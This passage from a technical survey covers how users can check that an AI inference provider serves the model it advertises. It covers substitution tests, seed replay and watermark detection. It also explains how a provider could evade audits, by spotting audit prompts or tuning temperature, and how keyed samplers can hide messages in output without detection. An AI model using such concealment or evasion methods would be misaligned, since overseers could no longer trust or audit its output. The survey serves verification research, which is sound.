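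The verifier next recomputes the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, keeps the temperature at which they sum to nearly zero, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, TokenRhythm generated honest replies locally under 16 to 19 configurations, with various temperatures, filters, repetition penalties, default prompts and number formats. For each configuration, it found the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and it used the largest of these counts as the threshold.

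TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 honest endpoints of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with 200 requests per audit. It set a 10% limit on how often the test could wrongly flag any one endpoint, and the highest rate was 6.9%. Without the penalty settings in the pool, the test would have flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short replies.

TokenRhythm measured detection by mixing real API replies from substitute models with replies it generated from the advertised model. The table gives detection rates for replies of up to 400 tokens.

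| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
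| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With short replies of up to 30 tokens, the test caught 10% substitution by the third party's Qwen3.6-27B only 33% of the time, but it caught the same level of substitution by the smaller Gemma 89% of the time. The median detection rate across all 16 combinations of substitute and reply format was 99%. An audit cost $0.007 to $0.155 in API charges, and scoring took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

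The fourth row of the table shows a serious gap. In long replies, the test could hardly detect the previous release of the same model when it was served from its developer's own platform, although it usually caught that release when another company hosted it. A provider using such a deployment could replace a quarter of its replies with little risk of being caught.

*API-TAIL* also misses quantization, by design. Its pool of legitimate configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies, so a host that quantizes counts as honest. With short replies, it flagged endpoints with roughly 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. A user who paid for 16-bit weights would do better with Gao and colleagues' test, provided that the reference copy uses the host's actual settings.

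Tolerating more variation also weakens the older tests. TokenRhythm adapted MMD and the rank test to the same pool of configurations, and neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. In a separate run closer to its original design, with ten replies per prompt, MMD detected nothing even when a quarter of the replies came from a substitute. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues allowed far fewer honest configurations. A test's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which configurations it accepts as honest.

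### Providers that cheat only sometimes

Partial substitution is hard to detect with tests that compare whole distributions. If a provider takes 10% of its draws from the substitute in the sky example, the probability of *blue* falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the discrepancy is 0.00015, compared with 0.015 under full substitution. The gap in each probability is a tenth as large, so its square is a hundredth as large, and the verifier needs about a hundred times as many replies. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts their test needs similarly grows in inverse proportion to the squared distance between the distribution of ranks and a uniform one.

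Counting outliers helps because a single substituted reply can stand out, but detection is still harder when the substituted replies are mixed with more honest ones. In the table's third row, 200 requests at 10% substitution contain about 20 substituted replies, and the detection rate is 69%. An audit of 400 requests at 5% also contains about 20, but the detection rate is 30%. The additional honest replies include some outliers too, so the threshold has to be higher.

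A provider can also choose which requests to treat honestly. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions, and a provider could recognise any fixed set of audit prompts in the same way. Gao and colleagues' repeated Wikipedia snippets would be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues and TokenRhythm instead use ordinary user conversations and send each prompt once, but a request that caps the reply at 30 tokens may still look unusual, and the cap leaves the rest of a normal reply untested. Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for any prompt on which the substitute would probably give unusual log-ranks.

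Recognizing even some of the audit's prompts helps the provider avoid detection. If it substitutes 10% of ordinary requests but spots half of the audit's prompts and answers those honestly, only 5% of the audit's requests are substituted. With 200 requests, this would cut the detection rate for the third-party Qwen3.6-27B from 69% to 19%.

The best defence is to audit traffic that the provider has no reason to treat differently. A customer could in principle apply the rank test and *API-TAIL* to replies already received in normal use, after calibrating them on similar prompts, because both tests need only one reply per prompt. An outside auditor cannot do this without the customer's records, and a clean result on the auditor's own account does not establish how the provider treats other accounts.

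Withholding log-probabilities does little to obstruct audits of open-weight models, because the verifier can compute them from the weights. All three tests need only text from the provider. The few log-probabilities that APIs typically return would not replace the weights. When TokenRhythm limited its scoring to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the detection rate for long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%. The test detects a substitute model by the tokens to which the advertised model assigns very low probability, and a top-20 list omits those tokens.

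### Matching the average likelihood

A simpler test is to compute the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of the provider's tokens under the reference model, and compare it with the value for honest replies. A provider can defeat this test by changing the temperature.

Honest draws in the sky example have an average surprisal of 1.14. The substitute's draws average 1.28 because it produces *pink* twice as often as it should. If the provider lowers the substitute's temperature to 0.66, its probabilities become about 0.46, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.06, and the average returns to 1.14. The provider then passes the test, even though it returns *grey* 38% of the time instead of 30%.

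Karvonen and colleagues carried out this attack with Llama 3.1 8B. They quantized either the weights to 4 bits or the model's stored attention data (the KV cache) to 8 bits, then tuned the temperature until the average cross-entropy matched that of the honest model. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance. Their method, Token-DiFR, which replays each draw with a known seed, still detected both changes.

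The attack works because the test checks only one number, which the provider can control with a single setting. MMD would still find a discrepancy in the sky example, though it would fall from 0.015 to about 0.0095. *API-TAIL* doesn't rely on the average, since it fits the temperature before counting outliers. But a lower temperature also makes a substitute model's strangest tokens rarer, and TokenRhythm's evaluation didn't include a provider that tunes its settings to keep the outlier count low.

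Cross-entropy is still useful for detecting accidental faults, because nobody tunes those to escape detection. Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as a fallback when the verifier doesn't know the seed, and found that it needs about five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. Cross-entropy also varies with subject matter, so the honest baseline has to come from similar prompts. For example, a list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the provider sampled both correctly.

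### Closed-weight models

Every test described so far needs a trusted source of honest replies. For a closed-weight model, the only source is the developer, and comparing the developer's service with itself can show only whether the service has changed.

Resellers are an exception, because a verifier can compare them with the developer's own service. Miao and colleagues do this with prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit sends the reseller 250 requests spread over five such prompts. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

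Each prompt produces a p-value, and the test combines them by averaging tan(π(0.5 − p)), which gives great weight to small p-values. If one of five prompts gives p = 0.001 and the others give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing prompt is enough. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. As with the other tests, a changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger an alarm. If the developer itself has switched to a cheaper model, the test will miss the change, because an honest reseller's replies will still match the developer's.

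For the developer's own service, the verifier can record replies today and compare them with next month's. MMD can make this comparison, but it needs too many requests for continuous monitoring. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper method, B3IT. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

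Suppose a small change to the model gives one of two tied tokens a logit lead of 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and a verifier would need about 9,900 draws to detect the change. At temperature 0.01, the lead is multiplied by 100 before the softmax, so the probability rises to 99.3% and a few draws are enough. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the evidence from each draw about a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if there is a single top token.

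The verifier finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and numerical noise make ties between the top tokens fairly common in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The verifier then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check takes three samples per prompt, or 15 requests, and measures how far the answers have moved from the baseline.

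Tests of B3IT used nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, which were altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. MMD reached 0.61 for the same cost, and reaching 0.88 with it would cost $67 a year. When the only change to a model was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87.

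They also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints and found some on up to 78% of them. They checked an earlier set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes happened because the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But with 8,760 tests a year, even a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 88 false alarms per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

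A safety update or a new server configuration can also break a tie, so an alarm doesn't mean that the provider has cheated. The test can also miss cheating, because the baseline itself may come from a cheaper model.

The method is also hard to apply to many of the newest closed models. It requires access to the first token the model generates, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It also requires a temperature at or near zero, which gpt-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 don't accept. The 131 endpoints were all inexpensive, with an average price of no more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on the most expensive closed models.

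## Which dishonest samplers cannot be detected from their output?

A provider can replace the random values in its sampler with values computed from a secret key, and no practical test of the replies will reveal the change to someone without the key. Anyone who holds the key can recognise the text, or even read a message hidden in it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) describe such a sampler in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* and prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that it cannot be detected without the key. They designed it as a watermark, but a dishonest provider could use it too.

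The sampler uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Suppose the provider gives this function an input it has never used before and takes the output as u for the sky prompt. The output falls between 0.50 and 0.80 for about 30% of possible keys, so *grey* keeps its probability of 0.30, and *blue*, *clear* and *pink* keep theirs. An ordinary sampler also computes u, using a seed, but here somebody keeps the key and can recompute u later.

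To make the text recognisable, Christ and colleagues write each token as a string of bits and draw the bits one at a time. A bit is 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise. Without the prompt or the model, the key holder can later recompute each u and score the text by adding ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. In text unrelated to the key, each bit scores 1 on average. In keyed text, low values of u go with ones and high values with zeros, which raises the average by the bit's entropy. If every position had the sky probabilities and each token took two bits, 100 honest tokens would score about 200, give or take 14, and 100 keyed tokens about 314.

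### The definition of undetectability

Christ and colleagues' definition imagines a program D that can query two services, choosing each prompt in light of earlier replies. The first service is always the original model. The second is either the original model again or the keyed sampler with a random key, and D outputs 1 or 0 as its guess. The watermark is undetectable if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

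|Pr[D(model, model) = 1] − Pr[D(model, keyed sampler) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in λ. Like an auditor of an open-weight model, D has a trusted copy to compare with. D can be the rank test, MMD, or any other efficient test, including ones not yet invented.

The sampler must never give the function the same input twice, or the values of u would repeat. It therefore draws the first tokens of each reply with true randomness and adds up their surprisals in bits, which gives the empirical entropy of the text so far. *Blue* adds 1 bit and *pink* adds 4.3. When the sum reaches λ, the tokens up to that point become the input r, and the sampler computes every later u from the key, r and the position. With λ = 128 and the sky probabilities at every position, reaching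 λ takes about 78 tokens on average. A reply that ends before then carries no mark, and neither does a greedy one, which has no entropy.

### Why no efficient test works

The proof first considers a sampler that takes u from a truly random function. Its replies differ from honest ones only if two of them share an r, because a new r always gives fresh values. Each r occurs with probability at most 1/2^λ, so the t-th reply repeats an earlier r with probability at most (t − 1)/2^λ. With λ = 128, the chance of any repeat in a billion replies is below one in 10^20.

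Once the keyed function is restored, if some test D could tell the sampler from an honest one, an attacker could use D to break the pseudorandom function. The attacker would connect an unknown function to the sampler and run D on the replies. D would flag the sampler if the function were the keyed one but not if it were truly random. If the pseudorandom function is secure, making that distinction is infeasible. The argument holds even for an auditor who has the weights and can compute every probability.

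The replies contain evidence of the dishonest sampling, but finding it takes too much computation. Christ and colleagues show that an auditor with unlimited computing time would need only a polynomial number of replies, because it could test every possible key against them. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

They also prove that the entropy condition is necessary. If a sampler often marks replies with at most t bits of empirical entropy, an auditor can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. For t = 10, each such reply has a probability of at least one in 1,024, so the auditor can measure how often it appears.

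### One reply or many

Most watermarks offer weaker guarantees. "Red-green" watermarks change the probabilities. The sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to choose a "green list" of tokens, then raises their logits. If *grey* and *pink* are on the list and the sampler doubles their weights, the four probabilities become 0.37, 0.44, 0.11 and 0.07. About 66 draws would be enough to detect the change in *grey* 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

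*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of a single reply, meaning that over the random choice of key, each token appears with exactly the model's probability. A provider that draws u = 0.62 once and uses it forever meets this definition, because *grey* had a 30% chance before the draw. But everyone who then sends the sky prompt gets *grey*.

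Kuditipudi and colleagues restore some variety by using a long list of n random values and starting each reply at a random place in it. A prompt can still have at most n different replies. In 1,000 long replies to the same prompt, an honest sampler would produce almost no duplicates, while this one would produce about 251 distinct replies with n = 256 and about 791 with n = 2,048.

Google's SynthID-Text, the most widely used watermark, can also preserve the distribution of a single reply. In its simplest form, the sampler draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. A keyed function of the candidate and the few tokens before it gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the sampler picks the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. If *grey* and *pink* score 1 and the others 0, the sampler picks *grey* with probability 0.495. If the scores are reversed, it picks *grey*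 with probability 0.105. The average is 0.30, the probability of *grey* under the model. A random key makes every assignment of scores as likely as its reverse, so each token keeps its original probability when averaged over keys.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorems that extend this result to several rounds and to a whole reply. For the result to hold over a whole reply, the sampler must leave out the watermark wherever the preceding few tokens have already occurred in that reply. But a provider that uses the same key for every reply favours the same words after the same tokens, so an auditor can look for that pattern across many replies.

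*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic has put a version of it in every Claude model released after August 2, 2026. SynthID-Text also has a setting that distorts the probabilities for a stronger signal, and outsiders cannot inspect either company's configuration. The deployed watermarks therefore preserve, at best, the distribution of a single reply.

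Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, judge all the earlier undetectable schemes impractical. They object to Christ and colleagues' scheme because editing the text destroys the mark. A dishonest provider might still use that scheme, since an accomplice may receive the reply unedited.

### Finding watermarks without the key

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, tested whether ordinary queries can reveal a watermark. For red-green watermarks, they gave models an opening such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, and asked them to complete the sentence with one of four fruits. They combined ten openings with nine digits and sampled each combination 100 times. A model without a watermark may prefer one fruit, but a watermark makes the preference change with the digit in the same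 way for every opening. For watermarks with a fixed list of values, they sent one prompt 1,000 times and counted the distinct replies.

The fruit test cost less than $3 and the counting test less than $0.30. Across seven open-weight models, the median p-values fell below 0.05 only when the model had the kind of watermark that the test was designed to detect. The fruit test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B. It detected no watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but this doesn't prove that they had none.

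Gloaguen and colleagues also tried delaying the watermark until the text had enough entropy, an idea from Christ and colleagues. This made the watermark harder to detect both with and without the key, but detection without the key weakened faster.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten versions of the fruit test on Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model that Anthropic states is watermarked, and none detected a watermark. One possible reason is that the test makes the model copy digits from the prompt. If the watermarking software treats the prompt as earlier text, the copied digits count as a repetition and switch the watermark off where the test looks for it. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open-weight model that treating the prompt this way makes the test fail while the watermark stays active, but could not establish whether Claude works this way.

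In a redesigned test, the model had to copy a 40-digit number without the spaces between its digits, then choose a fruit. The share of Fable's most frequent choice varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit, compared with 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. Under the planned analysis, the result was still "inconclusive" because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. The share also varied by 59 points for an open-weight model with no watermark, so large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

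The best evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic had listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked too. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points with no refusals, and its pattern across digits had a correlation of 0.86 with Fable's, as expected if they shared a key. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect, so a provider can pass such a test even when it states that it uses a watermark.

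### What a secret key can and cannot hide

Christ and colleagues' theorem shows only that a provider can hide how it chooses random values. If the provider runs a cheaper model through a keyed sampler, the usual statistical tests detect the substitution as well as they would without the key. Counting replies also exposes a provider that favours *grey* by returning it 51% of the time, even if it uses a key. Counting is an efficient test, so that provider's sampler is not undetectable. For the same reason, an undetectable sampler cannot make replies worse in any way that an efficient test could measure.

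Text that looks honestly sampled can still carry information to whoever holds the key. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that does this by a form of seed grinding. To send one bit, the sampler draws a block of tokens, computes a one-bit hash of it and redraws until the hash matches the bit, which takes two tries on average. The bits look random, so blocks that hash to 0 and to 1 stay about equally common. If every block contains enough entropy, no efficient test can distinguish the text from honest output without the key that reads the mark. The message in the paper is a digital signature, but the same method could carry encrypted customer data or model weights.

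Concealment reduces how much a sender can transmit. A sender who must preserve the probabilities of the four sky tokens can send at most their entropy, an average of 1.65 bits per token, instead of two.

An outside auditor cannot tell a harmless undetectable watermark from smuggled data. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could turn a watermark meant only to identify a model's text into a way to trace customers, by giving each customer a separate key and checking which key fits a text. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information, but Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can confirm or refute this.

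That conclusion may be too strong for detectable watermarks. Desyatirikov found matching patterns in different Claude models. A similar comparison between two customers' accounts might reveal that the provider uses a separate key for each, though neither study tried this. The comparison would not reveal separate keys if the watermark were undetectable.

To rule out a hidden key, a verifier therefore has to influence or check the random values the sampler uses, and either one requires the provider's cooperation.

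## Does replaying a reply with the same seed settle the matter?

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model replays a reply by working out which token the provider's seed should have produced at each position and comparing it with the token the user received. The keyed samplers of the previous section would normally fail this check, because their random values come from a secret key rather than the stated seed. A match ties the text to one model, one set of sampling settings and one stream of random values, but it doesn't show that the provider picked the seed fairly.

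### One pass over the finished reply

The obvious way to replay is to give the trusted copy the prompt and the seed, let it write its own reply, and compare the two texts. This fails once a rounding difference changes one token, because the two copies then continue different texts. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again alongside other traffic. The replies typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

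The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in one forward pass. This gives the logits for each position in the reply, computed only from the tokens before it. The verifier then regenerates each position's random values from the seed, applies the stated temperature and filters, and finds the token the sampler should have picked. A mismatch at one position doesn't affect the check at the next, because the verifier continues from the provider's token rather than its own.

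Engineers call this parallel processing of existing text "prefill" and generating new tokens one by one "decode". Prefill uses the hardware more efficiently. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of decode, so checking a reply takes much less computing time than writing it.

To catch early stopping, the verifier also has to check that the sampler picks the end-of-text token after the last visible token, unless the reply reached a stated length limit or stop sequence.

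### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 100, the second pair gives 0.8, and their sum rounds to 101.

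A graphics processor can switch between these two orders depending on how busy it is. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that sums rows of four numbers on two processing units. If it has one row, it gives each unit half of the row and then adds the two partial sums. If it has four rows, it gives each unit whole rows to add in order. The sum of the first row can therefore depend on how many other rows arrived with it. A hosted model processes many users' requests in batches whose size changes constantly.

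*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, concludes that replayed replies differ mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes this conclusion. A common explanation had been that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper points out that a graphics processor returns identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data.

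These tiny differences can change the reply. Karvonen and colleagues report that the company sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and received 80 different replies. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the next position, 992 replies had the same token and the other eight shared a different one.

Changing the type of processor, the software version or the number of processors that share the model can also change the order of the additions. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and a small rounding difference can change which ones. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, other users' requests can affect the choice too.

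### Deterministic inference and its cost

A provider can remove much of this noise with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang both offer modes that use them.

The fixed order prevents the processor from using the fastest method for each batch. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large offline workloads. The mode also slows down requests that don't need determinism. With 11 requests running together, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only about 415 when one of the 11 required determinism. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

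Both papers propose lower-overhead methods that keep most of the ordinary kernels. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, and discards everything after the first token that differs. It does this only for requests that require determinism. In the 11-request test, it reached 911 tokens per second. CoRun processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to the same size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, although it can be slower when the server is nearly idle.

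Besides using a different batch size from the verifier, the provider decodes one token at a time, while the verifier runs prefill over the whole reply. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vosti* whether the two procedures give exactly the same logits. The table shows how many of 384 comparisons matched to the last bit.

| Engine and mode | Attention software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
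| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | Triton | 384 | 384 |

The production modes can therefore work perfectly for one model and fail for another. Most of these mismatches may be too small to change a token, but they mean a verifier can't require identical logits.

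Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons, which covered seven models and varied the batch size, how the prompt was divided and whether cached results were reused. Computer-checked proofs show that its scheduling and caching cannot change the logits if the compiler and some other trusted components work correctly. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than vLLM's default modes. So far it runs only on a single graphics processor and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

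None of these systems guarantees identical results on different hardware or software. Deterministic results can also be wrong. As Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. A verifier could demand an exact match if they can copy the provider's setup exactly and their engine passes tests like those in the table. Comparing several hosts, each with its own hardware, requires a test that tolerates small differences.

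### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, is designed for Gumbel-max sampling and measures how far each of the provider's tokens was from winning the draw. Let z(v) be the verifier's logit for token v, T the temperature and g(v) the noise that the shared seed gives to v. The verifier computes z(v) + T·g(v) for every token. This is the total from the first section multiplied by T, which puts it in the same units as the logits and doesn't change the winner.

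If a is the token with the highest total and b is the token that the provider returned, the score is

δ = [z(a) + T·g(a)] − [z(b) + T·g(b)].

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same and positive otherwise.

The size of the gap matters because the noise is identical on both sides, so an honest mismatch can come only from the logits. Suppose the provider's logit for each token v is z(v) + e(v), where e(v) is a small numerical error. Because b won on the provider's machine,

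z(b) + e(b) + T·g(b) ≥ z(a) + e(a) + T·g(a).

Rearranging gives e(b) − e(a) ≥ δ. The score is therefore the smallest difference between two numerical errors that could explain the mismatch innocently.

In the first section's Gumbel example, the totals for *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *pink* were 2.390, 3.038, 0.913 and 0.672, so the verifier expects *grey*, which has the highest total. If the provider returned *grey*, the score would be zero. If it returned *blue*, the score would be 3.038 − 2.390 = 0.648. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the reference hardware, 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less, and 99.99% scored 1.93 or less. An honest provider would therefore score 0.648 or more on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens, but more than 1 in 10,000. *Pink* would score 2.366, a level an honest provider would reach on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens.

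If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter excludes the provider's token, the score is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. Numerical noise can cause this even in an honest reply, by pushing a token across the edge of the filter. This happened to about 0.04% to 0.05% of the tokens in the honest Llama runs. If such tokens occur independently, about one honest 500-token reply in five contains at least one, so a single excluded token is not proof of cheating.

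A single match is also weak evidence of honesty, because a cheaper model can return the same token. With shared noise, the substitute from the first section would pick the same token as the advertised model about 88% of the time, compared with 33% if the two drew independently. The verifier therefore averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

### How well the score works

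Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens per configuration. The reference configuration used vLLM on an H200 processor. Four honest variations used an older A100, four A100s sharing the model, four H200s sharing the model, or Hugging Face's software in place of vLLM. The other four configurations each had one deliberate fault. The table shows how often the provider's token exactly matched the one the verifier expected.

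| Configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and honest variations | 99% | 99% | 95–100% |
| Stored attention data (KV cache) in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues summarise the token match rate for honest replies as over 98%. That is true of the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B the rate fell to 97% on a single A100 and to 95% with Hugging Face's software. Most tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because one token is much more likely than the others at most positions in ordinary text.

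For the two smaller models, the average score was enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, and an 8-bit KV cache within about 1,000 to 5,000. Detecting these changes was harder with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The next table gives the AUC for that model at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
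| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

In the paper, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, measured over all false-alarm rates. When the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977, and the verifier needs about 1,000 tokens for near-perfect detection.

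The test missed the higher temperature completely because the verifier had pooled several honest setups to decide what counts as normal. At temperature 1.1, 99% of the tokens still matched, more than in the honest run on an A100, so any threshold that caught the wrong temperature would also have flagged that honest run. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, the score reliably detected even this fault within a few thousand tokens.

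Deciding which setups to accept takes some judgment. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software produced gaps as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the software out of the honest pool for their main results, although it ran the right model with the right settings. They say the user must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

They also simulated a bug in which the sampler ignored the probabilities in 1% of draws and chose at random among the top two tokens or, in a second version, the top 32. The average score detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B with fairly small samples. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with pooled honest setups, it missed the top-two version and did worse than cross-entropy on the top-32 version. Averaging can miss this kind of fault because it dilutes a few large gaps among thousands of zeros. When the verifier instead set every score below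 the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, it detected the top-two bug with an AUC of 1.0 from 10,000 tokens.

No single summary of the scores is best for every fault. Cross-entropy detects a small rise in temperature more easily, because the provider's tokens become slightly less probable on average even when few of them change. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests on the same scores, which takes almost no extra computation. The verifier then has to set stricter thresholds, because each added test is another chance for a false alarm.

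A result from 10,000 tokens, or 20 replies of 500 tokens each, can show how the provider usually behaves, but not that every reply was sampled honestly. If a provider altered one reply in a hundred, averaging it with the other 99 would hide much of the effect.

### How much freedom remains

Rinberg and colleagues start from a different quantity, the fixed-seed likelihood, which is the probability that an honest server would return a particular token given the seed, allowing for numerical noise. Without noise, one token would have a likelihood of 1 and all others 0.

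Inverse-CDF sampling is the simplest example. In the sky prompt, the boundary between *blue* and *grey* is at 0.50. To represent the noise, the verifier can replace the random value u with a normal distribution centred on u and measure how much of it falls within each token's interval. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01. If u is 0.62, nearly all of the distribution lies within the interval for *grey*, 0.50 to 0.80, so *grey* has a likelihood of almost 1. If u is 0.505, *grey* has a likelihood of 0.69 and *blue* 0.31, and the verifier should accept either. For Gumbel-max sampling, the verifier adds the noise to the totals and estimates the probability that the provider's token would have had the highest total.

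If the verifier rejects every token whose likelihood is below some threshold, a dishonest server can return only the remaining tokens without detection. It has no choice when only one token is acceptable, and one bit of choice when two are. Adding up these bits over a reply gives an upper limit on the server's freedom, whatever its purpose.

In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, only about 2% of positions were "branching points" at which noise left the next token undetermined. A 500-token reply would have about ten of them, which gives the server about ten bits of freedom if each offers two tokens. If every position were like the sky example, a server that had to preserve only the overall probabilities would have up to 1.65 bits of freedom per token, or about 825 bits for the whole reply.

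The method was tested on four models with 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a dishonest server had less than 0.5% of the freedom to choose tokens that it would have without verification, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. This result counts every token the verifier would accept, so it doesn't depend on guessing how the server might cheat.

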